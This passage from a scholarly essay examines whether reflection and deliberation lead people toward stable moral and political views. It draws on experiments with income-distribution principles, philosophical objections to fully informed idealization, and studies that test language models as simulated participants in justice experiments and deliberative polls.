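Each participant read one principle for judging income distributions, along with its opposite, and decided whether to accept either. They then made eight choices, each between two distributions of money for ten strangers. Andersson and colleagues designed the pairs to tempt people into violating the principle. They then showed half of the participants up to three of any conflicts between their choices and the principle they had accepted, and let them drop the principle, change the choice, do both or do neither.

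These are the results for the half who could see their conflicts, with about 150 people for each principle:

| Principle | Accepted it at first | Still accepted it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the higher lowest income | 49.7% | 9.8% |
| Prefer the higher total income | 48.1% | 14.2% |
| Prefer smaller income gaps, relative to the average | 27.7% | 4.7% |
| Transfer from richer to poorer if nothing is lost | 54.1% | 35.0% |
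| Transfer from richer to poorer even if some is lost | 40.5% | 12.8% |

The figures somewhat exaggerate how thoroughly people rejected the principles, because anyone who dropped a principle in even one of three conflicts counts as having given it up. But when Andersson and colleagues looked at each conflict separately, people still dropped the principle more often than they changed their choice, except with the principle of transferring money when nothing is lost.

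A person can resolve a contradiction between a principle and a choice by dropping the principle or by changing the choice, and logic alone doesn't favour either. Andersson and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, who used the same method on rules of rational individual decision-making and found that most people kept the rule and corrected the choice. We therefore can't predict what people will believe after reflection just from knowing that reflection removes contradictions.

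The order of the questions may also matter. Participants always saw the principle before the choices, and the choices were more recent and more concrete when people had to decide which to keep. An experimenter could reverse the order. If people then kept the principle, the original result would reflect question order more than considered judgment.

The exercise reduced measured disagreement about the principles, because people's answers become more alike when support falls from half to a tenth. But these participants agreed only about what they rejected. Andersson and colleagues did not offer them a guaranteed minimum with the highest total above it, the combination that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups strongly favored, and many of those who dropped a principle may have wanted something like it.

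The effect on opinions about real policies was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of support for equalizing incomes was 27.6 among people who didn't see their conflicts and 25.9 among those who did, and the averages barely differed. Differences on the other five policies were not statistically significant, except among people who had considered the principle about the lowest income.

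These results and Kurschilgen's point in opposite directions, perhaps because the exercises were so different. Stating what is right may make people surer of their ideals, whereas discovering that they have violated a principle may make them less sure. If so, researchers can't treat "more reflection" as a single condition, because whether people converge may depend on which kind of reflection they do more of.

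The experiment in Britain also comes closest to testing endorsement, since participants looked back at an earlier judgment and many decided it was wrong. But people nearly always prefer their current view to the one they have just abandoned. Someone manipulated into buying a car may also say they now see things more clearly.

Agreement from people who have not yet changed would be much better evidence. Organizers of a deliberative poll could ask participants who changed sides to write down why. They could then show these reasons to people who stayed at home and still hold the original opinion, and ask whether they accept the change as an improvement. A comparison group would read reasons from participants who had moved the other way. If both groups accepted the reasons equally often, that would show only that people are easy to persuade. If the first group accepted them much more often, the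 poll's result would be a short distance from ordinary opinion.

Before-and-after surveys don't provide this information. In Dallas, many Republican participants became more favourable to immigrants, but we don't know whether Republicans who stayed at home would have thought the participants' reasons were good.

People can also endorse a change before it happens. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is acting out of concern for Steve's victims. Fred already believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to do it. Losing the hatred would be an improvement by Fred's present standards, so outsiders wouldn't be imposing the change on him. Researchers could survey people about which influences on their opinions they would like to be rid of, then check whether deliberation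 reduces those influences.

### Whether a fully informed self makes sense

Philosophers have debated the endpoint for decades as part of a theory that something is good for you if you would want it for yourself with full information. The theory is attractive because getting what you actually want may not benefit you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

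Yet Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two possible lives fairly, a fully informed person has to know what each is like from the inside. Suppose she lives through them one after another, and one is the life of a fisherman who has never imagined leaving his island. She can't experience it as he does, because she remembers living in cities. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she remembers both the fisherman's contentment and the city-dweller's impatience with it, and has no obvious standpoint from which to decide between them.

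Sobel's deeper worry is that our limits help make us who we are. Murphy (1999) quotes his remark that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" things as we do, and compares it with the complaint that Rawls's parties are too abstract to choose anything. Someone who could take in every possible life at once might have lost whatever made them care about particular people and projects.

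Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that a person could survey all their possible lives from a bird's-eye view. Her other objection is that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information may change you so much that you have no reason to defer to the person you would become. That person may want you to give up music, and having once been you doesn't make their advice any more convincing.

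One reply to Sobel is that he demands too much precision. People compare careers and marriages with very incomplete knowledge, and their comparisons aren't worthless. A well-informed adviser could rank many lives confidently and leave others unranked. If some informed versions of you preferred the island and others the city, we could conclude that neither life is better for you. Yudkowsky calls this kind of disagreement spread, and his proposal already allows for it. But the extrapolation may then give no answer to the difficult questions that led people to consult it.

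Rosati also argues that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, and so can't make sense of someone who wants to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are themselves among a person's motivations. Yudkowsky similarly includes our wish to be better people, as with Fred's belief about hatred. This answer works when the person has a clear ideal and the informed self lives up to it, but not when the informed self has new ideals that the present person would reject.

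Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. Its authority over me therefore depends on how far its understanding is from mine. I have some reason to follow its advice if it could explain its reasons and I would accept them, but none if I could never understand them.

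Yudkowsky accepts such a limit when people deal with one another. He thinks a friend shouldn't act on a guess about Fred's wishes that Fred wouldn't readily agree with, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky also thinks a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes better than Fred does deserves no trust. He makes an exception for a machine that could extrapolate reliably. But governments consist of people, so by his standard a deliberative poll could not entitle a government to override citizens who had heard the arguments and rejected them.

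He also treats a warning differently from an instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. A cautious government could use deliberative polls in the same way. If informed participants strongly opposed a policy that the public supported, it could delay the policy and explain the objection. That requires much less authority than adopting the policy the participants preferred.

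Another difficulty affects anyone who thinks that wanting something is what makes it good. The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why such people should care about ideal conditions. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to check them. Someone who thinks that moral facts exist independently of our wishes can say that better conditions help us find them, but anyone who thinks that wishes create those facts has to explain why informed wishes do so and present wishes don't.

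The best answer is probably that people already want their wishes to depend on the truth. Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond, so correcting him serves a wish he has now. That justifies short extrapolations, such as correcting factual mistakes in a deliberative poll. The justification weakens as the changes go beyond what the person now wants corrected. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about their own good if it need not connect with their motivations, and the same question applies to a very distant extrapolation.

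Sobel's and Rosati's arguments do little to undermine deliberative polls themselves, because a participant can learn what a tariff does to prices without knowing what every possible life is like. The arguments do count against treating the participant's new opinion as the first step towards a fully informed one, because there may be no single fully informed opinion for it to approach.

### How much a failed test counts

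Experiments may refute claims about extrapolation more easily than they can support them, because a weekend of deliberation covers only the beginning of the process. Opinions that show no problems over a weekend may still develop them later. But if opinions already depend on the order in which people hear the arguments, extrapolating them over ten years seems unlikely to go well.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose you think there is an even chance that opinion on some question has a stable endpoint. You run a weekend-long test of whether the order of the arguments matters. You expect the question to pass with 90% probability if there is an endpoint and with 60% if there isn't, since a weekend is often too short for trouble to appear. If it passes, the probability of an endpoint rises to

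$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

If it fails, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2.$$

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but only if a question with an endpoint would almost always pass early on. A defender of extrapolation may deny this, because people who start with different views can move in opposite directions and still reach the same endpoint. If early differences often shrink, as they did in New Haven, the chance of passing when there is an endpoint may be only 65%. Either result then changes the probability of an endpoint very little, with a pass raising it to 52% and a failure lowering it to 47%.

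If the defender can answer every failure by saying that people needed more time, no result could count against the claim. The defender should therefore say in advance how much more information or discussion would make the order stop mattering.

Failures of the different tests also count against different claims. Kurschilgen's participants moved apart, which was evidence against a shared endpoint but left open whether each of them had an endpoint of their own. If people at home rejected the reasons that had changed participants' minds, that would mainly weaken the claim to authority, although a longer education might still persuade them. The philosophers' sensitivity to order is evidence against trusting brief reflection, even by experts, but only weak evidence against an endpoint that takes years of reflection to reach.

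An order effect that stayed the same size or grew as people learned more would be much stronger evidence against an endpoint. To look for one, researchers could give one random group the case for a policy on the first weekend and the case against it on the second, and give another group the same material in reverse order. From the third weekend on, both groups would receive identical new evidence. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 points, so researchers could easily detect an initial gap of 15 points and see whether it disappeared. If the gap were still 15 points after six weekends, anyone who defends the idea of an endpoint would need a good reason to expect further learning to close it.

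## Simulated participants as a further proxy

Testing whether an order effect lasts through six weekends would require a thousand people to attend all six. Some researchers now avoid such problems by replacing human subjects with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible writing. The researcher gives a model a description of a person and the instructions a subject would receive, then records its replies. Sessions cost little, and the researcher can repeat one with a single change, such as a different language. Simulated participants could also deliberate for much longer than people would be willing to.

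Earlier comparisons with human subjects gave some reason to try simulated participants. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger et al., 2026) cites a study in which simulated consumers reproduced 76% of the main effects in a set of published marketing experiments.

### Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment without people

Deck and colleagues repeated the income experiment with 33 simulated groups and compared them with 34 of the original student groups. They call this work translation, because every feature of the human experiment needed a counterpart in the simulation and each counterpart might affect the result.

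| Human experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|
| University students | Language models instructed to behave like college students |
| Ordinary memory | Written notes of limited length, which each agent keeps for itself |
| Free discussion with no upper time limit | Turns in random order, for ten rounds by default |
| Cash payments | Changes to a fictional bank balance |
| Test of whether subjects understood the principles | No test |
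| Freedom to propose a new principle | The original four principles only |

The main comparison used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Deck and colleagues then ran the experiment with three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) and with three American ones (OpenAI's gpt-oss and two versions of xAI's Grok). They also ran it with the simulated students' descriptions in English, Mandarin and Spanish. These are the numbers of groups that reached each outcome:

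| Groups | Floor constraint | Difference principle | Average maximization | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Main simulation | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main simulation, 88% of groups chose a floor constraint, compared with 68% of the human groups. With so few groups, a gap of that size could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$ on Fisher's exact test). Part of the gap comes from groups that failed to agree, and how often that happens depends on the rules of discussion. Among the groups that did agree, 29 of 30 simulated groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose a floor. Students and simulated participants also ranked the principles individually, before and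 after the group discussion. These rankings are better evidence of uniformity, since they moved more strongly towards the group's choice in the simulation than among the students.

Changing the models affected which principle the groups chose. With the Chinese models, the difference principle was almost as popular as a floor, which never happened with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students. But there were only three models from each country, so one or two unusual ones may explain the gap between countries. Changing the language mainly affected whether groups agreed. Nearly half of the groups using Spanish failed to agree, but 17 of the 19 that agreed chose a floor.

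### Whether the agreement means anything

The models' training text probably included discussions of Rawls and of these experiments. Deck and colleagues kept the original principles and income distributions and did not test whether the models recognized them. A model could therefore favour a floor because it has learned that students did. The Chinese models' results don't rule out this kind of repetition, since Rawls's answer is even better known than the students'. A better test would use new principles and figures, chosen so that repeating a published answer and reasoning about the incomes would lead to different choices.

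Simulated participants often start out alike, so the greater uniformity of simulated groups is also not evidence of better reflection. Agreement among real people is impressive partly because they could easily have disagreed. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave Korean survey questions to GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, with descriptions of different citizens. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched on the same traits.

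This limits the value of cheap sessions. Suppose the errors in $n$ simulated answers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. Their average is then only as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers, a number that can never exceed $1/\rho$. If the correlation is 0.2, 165 simulated participants are worth about 4.9 independent ones, and a million are worth 5.

Discussion doesn't reliably make up for the missing variety. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies. The simulated groups had about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and their views moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Yet the simulated discussions scored about as well as human ones for giving reasons and showing respect.

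Jang and colleagues also checked whether simulated participants respond to one another. They put agents in groups of six for three rounds of debate, and between 35 and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides. When the researchers repeated the exercise but let each agent see only its own earlier statements, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as before in five of the six models tested. Most of the shift in positions evidently didn't require other agents' arguments. The same comparison would show whether discussion contributed to the agreement that Deck and colleagues found.

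### A chooser with no social position

Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives a reason to take models' judgments more seriously. People cannot forget who they are just because an experimenter asks them to, so a rich person behind a veil still reasons from a lifetime of being rich. A language model has no class, sex or childhood to forget, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. It has also learned from the writing of people in many positions. Neuman suggests that it might reach impartiality by combining their standpoints into a "view from everywhere", whereas Rawls tried to remove them.

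Neuman is right about the weakness of the human experiments, but lacking a social position is not enough to make a chooser resemble Rawls's parties. Those parties care a great deal about their own share of primary goods, and the veil makes that concern impartial. A model with nothing at stake is more like an outside spectator, and Schokkaert and Tarroux found that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they express from other positions.

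A model is also trained on much that Rawls's thick veil hides, including detailed information about what people currently want. In this respect it is closer to Harsanyi's chooser, except that Harsanyi's chooser gives everyone equal weight. Training gives more influence to people who write a lot or whose writing is widely copied, and Neuman acknowledges that these tend to be affluent, well-connected people, often writing in English.

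Neuman also accepts that a model could sound impartial for reasons that have little to do with Rawls. It may be averaging the opinions in its training text or repeating the outlook of educated institutions. Developers may also have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion. To test for this, he proposes describing societies of invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, so that the model can't rely on sympathies toward familiar groups. Researchers could also compare models before and after developers train them to give approved answers.

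Results from Jang and colleagues already cast doubt on the idea that a model without an assigned identity combines many standpoints. They asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions, 80 times each, without describing any person. On six of the questions, all or about 99% of its answers were the same. Near-unanimity alone doesn't count against Neuman, since Rawls's parties would all agree too. But on one question, only 1% of the answers given without a description put adapting to climate change ahead of switching to renewable energy, compared with 97% when the model received descriptions of Korean citizens. If the model were combining the standpoints it can represent, its own answer should fall somewhere among them.

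Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when they asked four older models to divide goods fairly. The models' answers changed when they were told they were one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly. Two of the models also consistently chose the most equal division from a list but rarely proposed such a division themselves. Deck and colleagues' agents also chose from a list, so their choices may not show what they would have proposed.

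Neuman's more modest suggestion, that models could help people compare principles and notice neglected viewpoints, doesn't depend on any of this. People can judge an argument on its merits whether or not the model that produced it is impartial.

### Predicting a real deliberative poll

A model might also be useful if it could predict what people conclude after deliberating. Researchers could give it the briefing and each participant's answers from before a deliberative poll, then ask it to predict the answers they give afterwards. The model must not have seen the results, so it is safest to record its predictions before the event.

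The obvious comparison is with a forecast that nobody will change their mind. For each question $j$, let $b_j$ be the share of participants in favour before the poll, $a_j$ the share afterwards, and $f_j$ the model's forecast. A simple score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j |f_j - a_j|}{\sum_j |b_j - a_j|}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is no better than assuming no change scores 0. Researchers should also score predictions for individuals, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

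No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done exactly this, but two came fairly close. Jang and colleagues used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

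Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.2%, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.2 points. The six models were off by 10 to 29 points, and all of them ended with a majority against finishing. When the researchers gave the agents their real counterparts' initial answers, the models were still off by 5 to 16 points. The smallest error, 5.4 points, gives a score of $1 - 5.4/2.2 \approx -1.5$.

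The models did better on a measure that includes undecided people, whose share fell from 35.8% to 3.3% in the real poll. The table shows how much of the panel each forecast put in the wrong category:

| Forecast | Share in the wrong category |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| The six models, after debating | 13–29% |
| Undecided people divide in the same proportions as everyone else | 4% |

The last rule is easier to think of once the result is known, but it shows that beating a forecast of no change can take very little insight.

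All six models could correctly identify which side the real panel had favoured, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain their errors. Knowledge of the case may even have helped GPT-6-luna, another OpenAI model. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, final support among its agents fell from 45% to 19%, even further from the real result. The models were at a disadvantage because they had only short summaries and a few facts about each person, while the real participants spent three days together and questioned experts. A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when opinion barely moves.

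Wali and Tayyab's *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used the 2019 Dallas poll, where opinion on many policies moved much more. It gave five models descriptions of participants based on 13 characteristics such as age, race and party, but not the participants' earlier answers. The models answered the questions before and after reading a balanced briefing, without any discussion.

On five questions about the opposing party, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a ten-point scale, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 0.21 points. DeepSeek V3 had a similar error, 0.23 points, because its answers hardly moved. The other four models were off by 0.71 to 1.21 points, and the answers from one of them, GPT-5.1, became more hostile. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where its answers moved in the opposite direction from the participants' on only 12 of 47 questions.

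Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. Both models they tested this way became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change among people who had spent a long weekend discussing politics. So even when a model's answers move in the right direction, the arguments may not be the cause.

In *Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods*, Thakur, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) predicted individuals' later answers from their earlier ones. However, their participants were students watching presentations on skincare, ketchup and DNA storage, and the researchers added computer-generated responses to the data.

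Better tests are feasible. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses before-and-after results from four American deliberative polls to assess how language models influence people's views, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links individual survey answers to transcripts from an online event. Researchers could fit a model to past polls like these and then have it forecast a future one.

### Sessions longer than people would sit

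If a model forecast real polls well, researchers would be tempted to keep the simulation running and look for a stable endpoint. They would need to be careful, because simulated groups can converge for reasons other than debate. In Jang and colleagues' study, groups simulated with GPT-6-sol ended close together on six of seven questions, whether their members had all started in favour, all started against or been evenly split. Among people, that would be good evidence of a shared endpoint. But the groups ended on the side that most of the model's simulated citizens had favoured before any debate, and agents who saw only their own statements ended up in much the same place.

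Instructions can just as easily make simulated opinions look settled. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides when the instructions left out their starting position, but almost none did when a single line reminded them of it. A researcher who included that line might conclude that opinion had reached an endpoint.

A model that was accurate over one weekend might not be accurate over ten, since small errors could build up each time it used its own predictions as the starting point for the next round. Researchers could check its forecasts for a second or third weekend by bringing real participants back. Beyond that, they would have to assume that the model remained accurate.
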